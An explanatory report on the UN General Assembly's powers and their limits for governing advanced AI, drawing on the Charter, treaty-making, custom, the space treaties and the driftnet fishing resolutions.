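# What United Nations General Assembly Processes Can and Cannot Achieve for Governing Advanced AI

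## What the General Assembly can decide and how its decisions become rules

All 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) sit in its General Assembly (the Assembly), with one vote each. The Assembly opens a new session every September in New York, debates most issues on which governments disagree, approves the UN's budget, and has started the negotiations that led to many of the treaties now in force. In March 2024 it passed its first resolution devoted to artificial intelligence (AI), and it has since set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI.

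The General Assembly can claim to speak for more governments than any other body, which gives it legitimacy, meaning a recognised right to make rules for those it addresses. But it mostly lacks the power to bind them. Its formal decisions, called resolutions, are only recommendations to states, which may lawfully ignore them. Some resolutions still change what states do because enough governments find them worth following. Resolutions can also lead to law through treaties or custom, but both routes depend heavily on the states whose conduct is at issue.

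### What the Charter allows

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, lets the Assembly address a very wide range of subjects. Article 10 allows it to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter and make recommendations to member states or the Security Council. Article 11 covers the general principles of peace and security, including disarmament and the regulation of armaments. Article 13 requires the Assembly to start studies and make recommendations that encourage "the progressive development of international law and its codification", which is the textual basis for its part in treaty-making. Article 14 allows it to recommend ways to settle any situation likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations.

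AI fits easily under several of these headings, but there are two restrictions. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Security Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. Article 2 keeps the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", which a government could invoke against a resolution on how it licenses its own companies.

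The General Assembly's decisions are binding within the UN itself. Article 17 gives it control of the budget and of how much each member must pay, and Article 22 allows it to create any subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary. Together, these powers let a majority set up a panel of scientists or a negotiating committee without a treaty and charge the cost to all members, including those that voted against. However, under Article 19 a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a large contributor can withhold a lot of money before it suffers any penalty. A new body also has no powers that the Assembly itself lacks, so a UN panel can ask an AI company for its test results but cannot compel the company to hand them over.

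Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority of members present and voting for "important questions", which include the budget and recommendations on peace and security. Other questions need a simple majority. Abstentions do not count as votes, so they do not raise the number of votes needed. The Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote because no state objects, although the Charter does not mention this procedure. Consensus is attractive because no government can later protest that it opposed the text, but a single objection can block it.

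A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how consensus and voting interact. Governments had planned to adopt a political declaration on pandemics by consensus at a high-level meeting on 25 September, but the United States and a few other states objected, and the text went back to the Assembly. On 12 October the Assembly adopted it in a recorded vote, which publishes each state's position. The result was 153 for, 3 against (Argentina, Israel and the United States) and 2 abstaining, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026). The objectors could prevent consensus but not adoption. Since the declaration is not binding, losing the vote placed no legal obligation on them. This is generally true of Assembly votes, which helps explain why large majorities are fairly easy to find.

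### The Security Council and the veto

The Security Council is the UN body that can give orders. It has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council determines that a threat to the peace exists, it can require every state to cut trade or communications with the offender (Article 41), and it can turn to armed force if such measures are inadequate (Article 42).

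However, Article 27 requires nine votes and the concurrence of the permanent members on everything except procedure, so a "no" from any of the five defeats a text. Vetoes are frequent. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) covers one that China and Russia cast against a US-backed panel of sanctions experts on Iran's nuclear facilities. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* describes Russia's veto of 30 October 2026, which ended the UN's 35-year mission in Western Sahara.

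The Security Council could conceivably, as a legal matter, make a binding decision on AI if it found that a system or some use of it threatened the peace. But nearly all the companies that train the most capable AI models are American or Chinese, and both governments hold a veto, so the Council cannot bind either government against its will.

Uniting for Peace, resolution 377 (V) (United Nations, 1950), sets out what the Assembly does when a veto blocks the Council. If the Council fails to deal with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression "because of lack of unanimity of the permanent members", the Assembly takes up the matter at once. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. An emergency special session can open within 24 hours at the request of a majority of UN members or of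 nine Council members, and no permanent member can veto the Council's request.

By August 2024 the Assembly had held eleven emergency sessions of this kind (United Nations University, *Uniting for Peace*, 2024). At the first, in 1956, it called on Britain, France and Israel to withdraw from Egypt and authorised the first UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France left within weeks, though the United States was also pressing them hard to go. At the eleventh, which opened in 2022, it demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia did not.

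The procedure gives the Assembly no new powers, only a faster way to make recommendations it could already make. Gaston argues that the Assembly should use its own authority more boldly, for example by continuing peacekeeping functions that a veto has ended. That argument has some force for work that the UN itself carries out, but it does not help much with AI. Supporters would first have to persuade a majority that an AI development was a threat to the peace and that the Council had deadlocked over it. The Assembly would then be advising the same powers whose disagreement had caused the deadlock.

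### From resolution to treaty

The Assembly normally needs a treaty to bind states on a subject like AI. Treaty negotiations start with a mandate, a resolution that sets their task and rules. Delegations argue hard over the wording, because a mandate to draft a legally binding instrument makes a treaty the goal, while a mandate to "consider" a problem commits nobody to produce one. The decision rule matters as much. If the mandate requires consensus, any participating state can block a decision, which it cannot do alone in the Assembly itself.

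The work then goes to a special conference or to a negotiating committee, which the Assembly creates under Article 22. Usually any member state may take part. The committee meets for a few weeks at a time, often over several years, and its chair tries to reduce rival proposals to a single draft. When states agree that a problem exists but not on what to do about it, they often settle for a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves most of the hard duties to later agreements.

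Adoption fixes the treaty's wording, by consensus or by vote. By default, the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the treaty that governs how treaties work, requires two thirds of the states present and voting at a conference, but negotiators may choose a different rule. Adoption alone does not bind any state. States then sign the treaty, which has a modest legal effect. A state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to join, though it can end this duty by making clear that it will not become a party.

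Ratification is the step by which a state accepts a treaty's duties, and each state follows its own constitution in doing so. In the United States, for example, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, which a president who has signed it may never obtain. A state becomes a party by ratifying, or by acceding later without having signed. The treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force, and negotiators set the condition for that in the text. They typically require a certain number of ratifications, but they can also require ratification by particular states. Requiring particular states protects parties from being bound while a rival stays free, but it also allows any one of those states to hold up the treaty for everyone.

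A text can stall at any stage. The World Health Organization's (WHO's) pandemic agreement is a current example from outside the Assembly. WHO's members adopted it in 2025, but Global Issues reported that, as of October 2026, they could not open it for signature because they had not finished an annex on sharing pathogen samples and the vaccines, treatments and tests developed from them. They will return to the annex in May 2027, and ratification cannot begin until they finish it.

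The last step is national law. Treaties mostly place duties on governments, which carry them out by passing statutes, licensing firms, inspecting them and punishing violations. This is the only dependable way for a treaty to bind an AI developer, because companies have no seat in the Assembly, do not ratify treaties and have no duty to obey the UN. If a treaty required safety tests before the release of a powerful model, a developer would have to run them only if a state with authority over it had made them compulsory.

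A state that does not join a treaty has no obligations under it. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent, and under Article 35 a third state takes on an obligation only by accepting it expressly in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the near-identical rule in a related convention, notes that the lawyers who drafted the rule hardly debated the principle but argued about its consequences and exceptions.

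The central difficulty for AI is that a state with the capability a rule targets keeps its legal freedom if it does not join, and so do its companies at home. Parties retain some leverage over those companies because they can keep products that have not passed the tests out of their own markets. That would not affect a model that a company in a non-member state trains and uses only at home.

### When a resolution becomes evidence of custom

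A rule can bind states without ratification if it becomes customary international law. This happens when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it, a belief known as *opinio juris*. Because the Assembly's votes are a public record of what governments think, a resolution may help to prove that belief.

The International Court of Justice (1996, para. 70), the UN's principal court, accepted that Assembly resolutions, though not binding, "may sometimes have normative value". It did so in an advisory opinion, requested by the Assembly, on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is lawful. Resolutions can be evidence that a rule exists or that *opinio juris* is emerging. Whether a given resolution has this effect depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states regard its content as law. A series of resolutions may show *opinio juris*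 developing over time.

The Court then applied the test to a long series of resolutions, beginning in 1961, in which the Assembly had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal. Some states argued that these resolutions merely confirmed existing law on the conduct of war, so votes against them made no difference. Others answered that the resolutions were not binding and that many states, including some nuclear powers, had not approved them.

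The Court found that the resolutions fell short of establishing a specific prohibition on the use of nuclear weapons. Several had passed with substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. The 1961 resolution also counted against a prohibition, because in it the Assembly applied general principles to nuclear weapons. The Court reasoned that if a specific prohibition had existed, the Assembly could simply have referred to it.

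The states that wanted a ban also cited state practice, as nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The nuclear powers and their allies replied that they had always reserved the right to use one, and that the circumstances had fortunately not arisen. Because states explained the non-use so differently, the Court declined to find *opinio juris* in it. The Court did see a "nascent" legal belief in the majorities that voted for General Assembly resolutions each year, but a number of states still practised deterrence, which prevented a rule from forming.

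So 35 years of resolutions with large majorities had not produced a customary ban. Under the opinion, resolutions can still lead to custom when the capable states support them and then act on them, but a majority has little prospect of binding those states without their support. The prevailing view among international lawyers makes this harder still, because a state that objects openly and persistently while a custom is forming is exempt from the rule even if it does form. A resolution against building some kind of AI would lack both the practice and the belief that custom requires if the countries able to build it voted no and carried on.

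### Where advanced AI is made

"Advanced AI" loosely means the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them, which can write software, do research or operate computers with little supervision. Training and running these systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so the supply of this computing power, or compute, is the best available measure of which states a rule would have to reach.

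According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States as of October 2026. About 10 per cent had gone to China, including the chips it makes itself, and the remaining 18 per cent or so to all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned an estimated 71 per cent of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

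The Chinese figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share of leading chip capacity at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch's median estimate would make up roughly a third of China's total. China's share of compute also understates its importance as a supplier of AI to other countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes governments elsewhere as facing a choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

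Governments have lost ground to companies as well. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing had grown rapidly while that of governments and universities shrank. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, adds that the ability to build new models and understand their strengths and weaknesses lies mainly with the laboratories that make them. A state that wanted to check compliance with a treaty would need the laboratories' cooperation or the legal power to demand it. Almost all the chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and TSMC is based in Taiwan, which has no seat in the Assembly.

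If the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI by 191 votes to 2, with only the United States and China against, and all 191 states then ratified a treaty, more than four fifths of the world's AI compute would still be in countries that had accepted no duty. But because compute is so concentrated, a rule on advanced AI that both countries accepted would cover most of the field from its first day, which is not true of a rule on small arms or carbon emissions. The Assembly's history can help answer whether a vote of all states makes such acceptance more likely.

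Four questions help assess each episode in that history, from the space treaties of the 1960s to the AI votes of autumn 2026. The first is who gave the mandate and by what vote, which often shows early on which governments mean to stay away. The second is whether the states with the relevant capability joined, since a long list of parties may consist largely of countries that had nothing to give up. The third is what exactly the duty was and how anyone checked it, since a promise to cooperate is much easier to obtain, and much harder to break, than a limit that inspectors can measure. The fourth is how much the rule changed what states or companies did, compared with what they would have done without it. This is the hardest to settle, because governments often sign up to what they had already decided to do, so a treaty that everyone obeys may have changed very little.

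## Outer space rules, with and without the space powers

The Assembly's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space drafted one of the Assembly's most successful treaties and one of its least successful. The Assembly set up the committee soon after the first satellite launches. In the mid-1960s it had 28 members and tried to reach decisions without voting. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 118 parties, including the three states that launch their own astronauts (the United States, Russia and China). The Moon Agreement of 1979 has 17 parties, none of them among those three.

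The United States and the Soviet Union had settled the main points of the 1967 treaty with each other before the Assembly endorsed it. The Moon Agreement would have committed them to sharing control over an activity they expected to be able to carry out alone.

### How two governments settled the 1967 treaty

The committee's lawyers met for more than three weeks and agreed on none of the proposals before them, according to the *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962). The Soviet Union wanted a signed declaration that would reserve space activity "solely and exclusively" to states and condemn spy satellites. The United States offered narrower texts on rescuing astronauts and paying for accidents.

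By October 1963, direct talks had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to an understanding that neither would put nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials had to decide what form it should take. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their meeting of 8 October records that President Kennedy did not want an executive agreement, and that an Assembly resolution "would avoid Congressional problems". So the Assembly was useful partly because its resolutions are not binding. The officials planned an accompanying American statement in place of a withdrawal clause. Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, on 10 October, and the Assembly adopted resolution 1884 by acclamation on 17 October.

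The wording reflects this sequence. In resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), the UN General Assembly first welcomed the two powers' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space, then called on all states to refrain from doing so.

In December 1963, the UN General Assembly then adopted Resolution 1962, the *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States*, also without a vote. Under the declaration, all states were free to explore space and none could claim sovereignty there. Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, notes that the declaration included most of the Soviet Union's draft from the previous year. But the Soviet Union had to give up the clause on spy satellites and the ban on private activity.

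Many lawyers came to regard these principles as customary law even before the treaty existed. Both states capable of spaceflight in 1963 had written the principles and meant to follow them. The resolutions against using nuclear weapons never gained customary status, because several nuclear-armed states opposed them.

The prospect of astronauts landing on the Moon led governments to turn the principles into a treaty. President Johnson proposed one on 7 May 1966, and the Soviet foreign minister put forward a very similar list of principles on 30 May. Both governments submitted full drafts on 16 June. Dembling (1997), in *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*, describes the bargaining from the American side. The US draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of space. The Americans accepted the wider scope, and in return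 the Soviet delegation agreed to consider American provisions on reporting and on access to installations.

Other governments did have some influence. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations backed the Soviet position on scope, and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt) drafted the compromise on reporting. The hardest dispute was over ground stations for tracking spacecraft. The Soviet Union wanted to require any country hosting a station for one space power to offer the same to others. The United States and its supporters refused, and the committee adjourned without a solution. Private talks among the two powers and the host countries produced a much weaker duty to "consider" requests on an equal basis.

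The Assembly endorsed the text by acclamation on 19 December 1966. Sixty states signed it on 27 January 1967, the day it opened for signature. It needed five ratifications to enter into force, including those of the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, and did so that October. Johnson's *Statement by the President Announcing the Reaching of an Agreement* (1966) described the treaty as putting the "no bombs in orbit" resolution into treaty form.

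The treaty also lets any state join. The American draft would have excluded Communist China, which did not then hold China's seat at the UN, but the United States gave way. China acceded in 1983, twenty years before it first launched an astronaut. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 parties, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists Latvia and Malaysia as joining later that year.

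### What the treaty leaves unchecked

Parties to the Outer Space Treaty may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or elsewhere in space. The International Trade Centre points out that states may still send weapons through space, so the ban does not cover ballistic missiles. Conventional weapons in orbit are also lawful. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union tested a system that would have released a nuclear warhead before completing a full orbit, and the United States did not call this a breach.

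The treaty's verification provisions are weaker still. President Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the UN verify every launch, but the treaty contains nothing like that. The United States also sought compulsory reporting of space activities and access to installations on the Moon "at all times". Dembling reads the final text as letting parties decide whether to report at all. Visits to another state's Moon base depend on reciprocity, and no party has a right to inspect a satellite. The treaty has no inspectorate like the one that checks nuclear material under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both powers' drafts included an article on settling disputes, but both powers dropped it to save time.

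No state is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit, but the treaty may not deserve much of the credit. Both powers had already announced they would not do it, and a bomb in orbit offered few advantages over a missile on the ground. The rule came under more strain in 2024, when American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it and vetoed a Security Council text that would have reaffirmed the ban. The treaty gave other parties no way to check who was right.

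The ban on national claims has held up better. When Colombia ratified the treaty in 2024, it declared that a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, belonged to its territory. At least ten governments objected, including Russia and the United States. Protest is enough to defend this rule because a territorial claim is useless unless a state makes it publicly. A government that put a warhead inside a satellite would try to hide it. Most of the things a treaty on advanced AI might restrict, such as a training run or an untested internal model, are more like the warhead because they can be useful while hidden.

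### The Moon Agreement and the common heritage clause

Argentina, France and Poland began pressing for a separate treaty on the Moon in 1969, and the Soviet Union submitted a draft in 1971. A declassified American intelligence memorandum from that September describes the draft as largely redundant and "proposed largely as a time consumer", and says that the United States would support it. Two space lawyers who discuss the memorandum in McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* suspect that both powers wanted to keep the committee too busy to take up anything that might restrict them. One agency's memorandum is weak evidence of Soviet motives, but it suggests that the United States did not expect much from the treaty.

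The project then gained Article 11, which declares the Moon and its natural resources to be the common heritage of mankind. Under the 1967 treaty, space is open to all, and many governments take this to mean that whoever can reach a resource may use it, as a fishing boat may take fish on the high seas. Common heritage is more restrictive because use must follow rules that the international community sets together. Parties to the agreement undertake to create an international regime once mining "is about to become feasible". The regime would share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration.

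Supporters of the clause feared that without it, the few states with rockets would take everything of value before anyone else arrived. The objections came mostly from those who hoped to mine. Investors would bear the cost and risk without knowing what share of the proceeds a future regime would let them keep. It was also unclear whether mining could begin before the regime existed, because Article 11 can be read as a moratorium. In a 2020 executive order, President Trump rejected the agreement by name and complained that the legal uncertainty had "discouraged some commercial entities". Congress had already given American citizens the right to own the space resources they extract in a 2015 law.

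The Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement without a vote on 5 December 1979. Adoption bound no state, so the two space powers could let it pass without objecting, and neither signed. The agreement could take effect once any five states ratified it, so in 1984 it became binding on a handful of countries that could not reach the Moon. The United Nations' register entry, *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, lists 17 parties. France and India signed in the early 1980s but have never ratified.

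Saudi Arabia joined the Moon Agreement in 2012. It gave notice of withdrawal on 5 January 2023, with effect a year later, and became the first state to leave any of the UN's five space treaties. The government gave no reason. In *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia's withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, Listner considers the move unsurprising, given the country's interest in developing its space sector and its signing of a rival set of rules less than six months earlier.

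### The Artemis Accords

That rival set is the Artemis Accords, which the United States opened for signature with seven partners in October 2020 and named after its programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The Accords are a non-binding political commitment. Signatories affirm four of the five UN space treaties, leaving out the Moon Agreement. They also affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", which is the American reading of the 1967 treaty. They promise to inform the UN of their mining and to contribute to further rule-making in the UN committee, but they do not promise to wait for its results.

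The Accords gained their first 24 signatories in less than three years. Shaw (2026), in *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*, puts the number at 77 as of 19 October 2026, more than four times the membership of the Moon Agreement. Some states belong to both, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, and Australia has told the UN committee that it sees no conflict. The comparison somewhat overstates the Accords' success, since signing a non-binding text commits a state to little. Many of these governments also hope for a place in the American programme, and the Moon Agreement offered no similar benefit.

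The main lesson of the Moon Agreement for AI is that a leading power can stay out of a treaty and still shape the rules. The United States kept its legal freedom by not joining, then used its lead to gather support for its own interpretation of the rules, without needing the Assembly's permission. A government whose companies lead in AI could do much the same by offering access to chips or models to countries that endorse its standards. The method has a serious gap, though, because China and Russia have not signed the Artemis Accords and are planning their own lunar base. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty therefore remains the only general set of space rules that binds all three countries. Another such treaty looks unlikely. At the 2026 session recorded in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, the American delegation called the existing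 framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements.

### Could Article VI be a model for AI companies?

A treaty normally affects companies only through the laws its parties choose to pass. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty goes further by making each state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

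Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, traces this rule to the Soviet attempt to keep private business out of space altogether. The United States would not accept that, and the two sides compromised on what he calls "private activity but public responsibility". The 1963 declaration set out this compromise, and the treaty repeated it almost word for word. The rule is stricter than the general law of state responsibility, under which a government usually answers for private conduct only if it failed to take due care. It applies even to a government with no space law, and according to Aoki, Jah and Hobe, the state remains responsible for its companies' wrongful acts whatever its space legislation provides. Von der Dunk (2019), in *Scoping National Space Law*, describes Article VI as the primary international obligation behind national laws on private space activity.

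If the United States and China accepted such a rule for AI, neither could dismiss a dangerous act by one of its developers as a private matter, and other governments would know whom to hold responsible. But making the rule work would take much more than copying the text.

Article VI makes states answerable for breaches of rules elsewhere in the treaty, such as the ban on orbital weapons. An AI version would therefore need rules of its own, for example a duty to report large training runs or to test models for specified dangers before release. It would also need a minimum standard of supervision, which the space treaty lacks. National space laws differ even on whose activities they cover. Without a standard, a developer could move to the country with the most relaxed regulator, and that country could still claim to be supervising it.

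Regulators would need a point at which to intervene. A rocket launch is rare and conspicuous, and a state can stop it by withholding a licence. Training a leading model is much less visible, but it requires so many chips that states could conceivably require a licence above some threshold of computing power. Continuing supervision would be harder. An operator can keep control of a satellite for as long as the satellite works, but a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) loses control of the copies. A state could license the decision to publish but could not supervise what others did with the model afterwards.

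An AI treaty would also have to make clear which state is responsible. The 1967 treaty does not define "national activities", and von der Dunk describes three schools of interpretation. Some lawyers look to the company's nationality and others to the state that launched the object. The launch test fails when a company buys a satellite already in orbit, because the company's government had no part in the launch. A third group holds a state responsible for whatever falls under its jurisdiction, by territory or nationality, and this reading fits best with later UN texts. If an American company trained a model in a Gulf data centre, this reading would make both governments responsible. That is workable if the AI treaty names one of them to take the lead, but otherwise each may leave the job to the other.

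Reaching political agreement would be harder than drafting the text. When the superpowers struck their bargain in 1963, there was almost no private space industry to object. Even the United States had entrusted its satellite communications to Comsat, a government-created monopoly. Washington secured the legality of private spaceflight in exchange for responsibilities that were then a very small burden. AI companies already operate legally and are among the most valuable in the world, so their governments would be taking on a large new liability. The main thing either government could gain in return is the same duty on the other's companies, which would be worth little if it could not check whether its rival was honouring that duty. The Outer Space Treaty has almost no verification provisions to copy.

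## Driftnet fishing and a non-binding resolution that was largely obeyed

The states that could reach space either wrote the Assembly's space rules or stayed out of them. Driftnet fishing is a rarer case, in which states gave up a profitable activity they wanted to continue. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose fleets fished for squid in the North Pacific with nets tens of kilometres long, all opposed a ban. In December 1991 the Assembly called for a worldwide halt by the end of 1992. All three agreed to stop, although the resolution was only a recommendation with no provision for enforcement and Taiwan was not a UN member.

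The United States had threatened to close its market to fish from countries that continued driftnet fishing, and this threat explains much of the compliance. The resolution also mattered, because it turned an American demand into a worldwide one with a fixed date.

### The nets and the catch

A driftnet is a wall of nylon mesh that hangs from floats and drifts with the current, trapping whatever swims into it. Squid crews set their nets in the late afternoon and hauled them in the next morning. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the nets hung 9 or 10 metres deep, and crews that carried observers in 1989 set an average of roughly 39 to 50 kilometres of net at a time. Japanese boats began fishing for squid this way in 1978 and found it more efficient than jigging, which uses lines of hooked lures. FAO's figures for 1988 show 463 Japanese, 166 Taiwanese and 141 South Korean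 squid driftnetters. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989) puts the total at more than a thousand vessels across all oceans and all kinds of catch.

In 1990, American, Japanese and Canadian observers sailed on 74 Japanese squid boats, covering about a tenth of that fishery. *International Regulation of Driftnet Fishing* (Jenkins, 1993) reports that they counted 7.9 million squid in the nets, along with 3.2 million pomfret (an ocean fish), 81,956 blue sharks, 30,464 seabirds and 1,758 dolphins. *Incidental catch of marine birds in the north pacific high seas* (1993) estimates that all three fleets together caught about 416,000 seabirds that year. Wetherall, Balazs and colleagues estimated that the three fleets' nets caught about 6,100 turtles and killed at least 1,700 of them.

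The figures are better evidence of waste than of lasting damage, since a count of dead animals does not show whether a population can withstand the loss. The Japanese industry made this point and called for more study. The case against driftnets was weakest on salmon, which mattered most to American fishermen. Pella, Rumbaugh and Dahlberg (1995), in *Incidental Catches of Salmonids in the 1991 North Pacific Squid Driftnet Fisheries*, estimated that the legal Japanese and South Korean squid boats killed about 66,000 salmon and related fish in 1991, even using the method that gave the higher figure for Japan. They called this catch minor compared with that of Alaska's coastal fisheries and small compared with the illegal catch.

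### From a loose resolution to a firm one

The 1989 negotiations centered on the burden of proof. The United States and 17 other countries proposed to halt all driftnet fishing on the high seas by 30 June 1992, unless governments agreed that they could prevent unacceptable harm. Japan proposed a halt only if scientific data confirmed the need for one. Uncertainty would therefore have ended the fishing under the American draft but not under the Japanese one.

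The UN General Assembly adopted a compromise, resolution 44/225, without a vote in December 1989. It kept the June 1992 date but exempted any region where the states concerned took effective conservation measures based on "statistically sound analysis". It also called for driftnetting in the South Pacific to end by July 1991 and for expansion elsewhere to stop immediately.

For two years the resolution had limited effect outside the South Pacific. Boats reportedly expanded into the Indian Ocean despite it. Taiwan's government said it respected the resolution in principle, but its spokesman later acknowledged that it had not made a final decision to comply.

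By 1991 the observers' data were available, and the United States pressed for a ban without exemptions. Japan circulated a rival draft in October. The two governments reached a compromise at the UN on 25 November, and the Japanese cabinet approved a halt the next day, according to the International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Environmentalists Finally Hook Japan to End the Use of Drift Net Fishing* (1991).

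The UN General Assembly (1991) adopted resolution 46/215 by consensus on 20 December. It called on states to halve their driftnet fishing by 30 June 1992 and to stop it on the high seas by 31 December 1992. The final deadline was six months later than the United States had wanted, but the resolution dropped the regional exemption and moved the burden of proof to the driftnetting states. The preamble justifies the halt partly by noting that governments had reviewed the data and "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact".

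### Trade threats, fishing grounds and campaigns

The United States began pressing driftnet fishing countries before the Assembly took up the issue. A 1987 US law required the government to negotiate monitoring agreements with countries whose driftnets caught American fish and other marine life in the North Pacific. If a country refused, the Commerce Department had to certify it under the Pelly Amendment, an older law that lets the president ban imports of a country's fish. Japan signed on 23 June 1989, six days before the deadline. South Korea and Taiwan signed late, so the United States certified both, but it imposed no sanctions. The agreements put observers on the boats, so the threat of sanctions also produced much of the evidence on which the Assembly later acted.

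The pressure grew in 1991. In August the US Senate passed a bill to ban marine products from countries that defied the UN's deadline. Taiwan announced the same month that it would comply, "under threat of U.S. trade sanctions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Agrees to Ban Drift Nets*. Japan reversed its position in November after "intensive pressure" from the American secretaries of state and commerce, according to a Washington source in the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Fishing Industry to Halt Use of Drift Nets*. The decision stunned Japan's squid fishermen, whose association put the cost of a ban at $770 million a year.

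South Korea held out after Japan and Taiwan had given way. One of its diplomats argued in the Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Pressed to Ban Drift Nets* (1991) that Japan could convert its newer boats, whereas South Korea's were fit only for hauling "garbage and waste". But American officials were reopening talks, and South Korea gave in within weeks. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Bangor Daily News' *U.N. bans drift nets* reported that all three governments had agreed to abide by it.

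In November 1992 the United States passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which made the sanctions close to automatic and turned the Assembly's recommendation into a condition for selling fish to Americans. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *U.S. Actions Taken on Foreign Large-Scale High Seas Driftnet Fishing* (2016) sets out the steps. Once the commerce secretary identifies a country whose boats use large driftnets on the high seas, the United States must bar those boats from its ports, and the president must open talks with the country within 30 days. If the talks do not end the fishing within 90 days, the president must ban imports of the country's fish, fish products and sport fishing equipment. If that does not work within six months, the president may extend the ban to other goods.

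The Pacific island states had leverage of their own, because they controlled access to valuable tuna grounds. In November 1989 they concluded the Wellington Convention, which commits its parties to keep nets longer than 2.5 kilometres out of their 200-mile fishing zones and driftnet boats out of their ports. These zones cover much of the South Pacific, and Japan wanted to keep fishing there. That month Japan said it would cut its driftnet fleet in the region from 60 boats to 20, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drift-Net Fishing to Be Banned in S. Pacific*. Japan then suspended driftnetting in the region for the 1990–91 season, a year before the UN's date.

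Environmental groups kept driftnet fishing in the news. A 1990 Greenpeace expedition documented sharks, dolphins and other animals dying in the nets. In North America, campaigners, commercial fishermen and native communities who disagreed about much else lobbied together for a ban.

### After the deadline

Boats that fish illegally do not register as driftnetters, so patrol sightings are the best evidence for the years after 1992. The National Marine Fisheries Service compiled sightings by six governments in the North Pacific from 2000 to 2016. Patrols saw 2 driftnet vessels in 2000, a peak of 98 in 2006, and no more than 3 a year from 2009 onwards. Some of the increase before 2006 may reflect the extension of patrols from summer into autumn, and the totals count some boats more than once. Patrols cover only part of the ocean, so a comparison with the 770 squid boats of 1988 is rough, but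 a fleet of that size could hardly have kept working unnoticed.

China became a partner in enforcement. In 1993, after the US Coast Guard had sent two Chinese boats home, the United States and China signed an agreement on implementing resolution 46/215. It allows officers of either country to board the other's vessels if they suspect driftnetting, and Chinese officials to sail on American patrols. By 2016 China had sent 103 officials, and the cooperation had led to action against 18 vessels.

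Compliance was worse elsewhere. In 1996 the United States identified Italy under the 1992 law for driftnetting in the Mediterranean. Italy agreed to measures to end it and avoided an import ban, but until 2015 its exporters had to document that certain fish had not been caught with driftnets on the high seas.

In the Indian Ocean, Iran reported 752 driftnet vessels operating outside its own waters in 2009, nearly as many as the three squid fleets had in the North Pacific in 1988. Little is known about how much net these boats set, but European crews estimated that some Iranian nets were 6 to 10 kilometres long. Pakistani boats regularly set nets of 10 to 12 kilometres. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, a regional body of fishing states, banned nets longer than 2.5 kilometres on the high seas that year, then repeatedly put off checking whether the ban was working.

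### Was it the resolution or the trade threat?

The same resolution applied in the Indian Ocean, where enforcement was weaker, and there it seems to have changed little. American patrols concentrated on the North Pacific, and the United States already restricted most trade with Iran, so a fish embargo would have been a weak threat. The timing in 1991 also suggests that the trade threat mattered more than the resolution. Taiwan promised to comply more than a year and a half after the 1989 resolution, and Japan's cabinet made its decision almost a month before the Assembly adopted the second resolution. Jenkins concluded that driftnetting would still have been flourishing in 1993 without the pressure from opposing countries.

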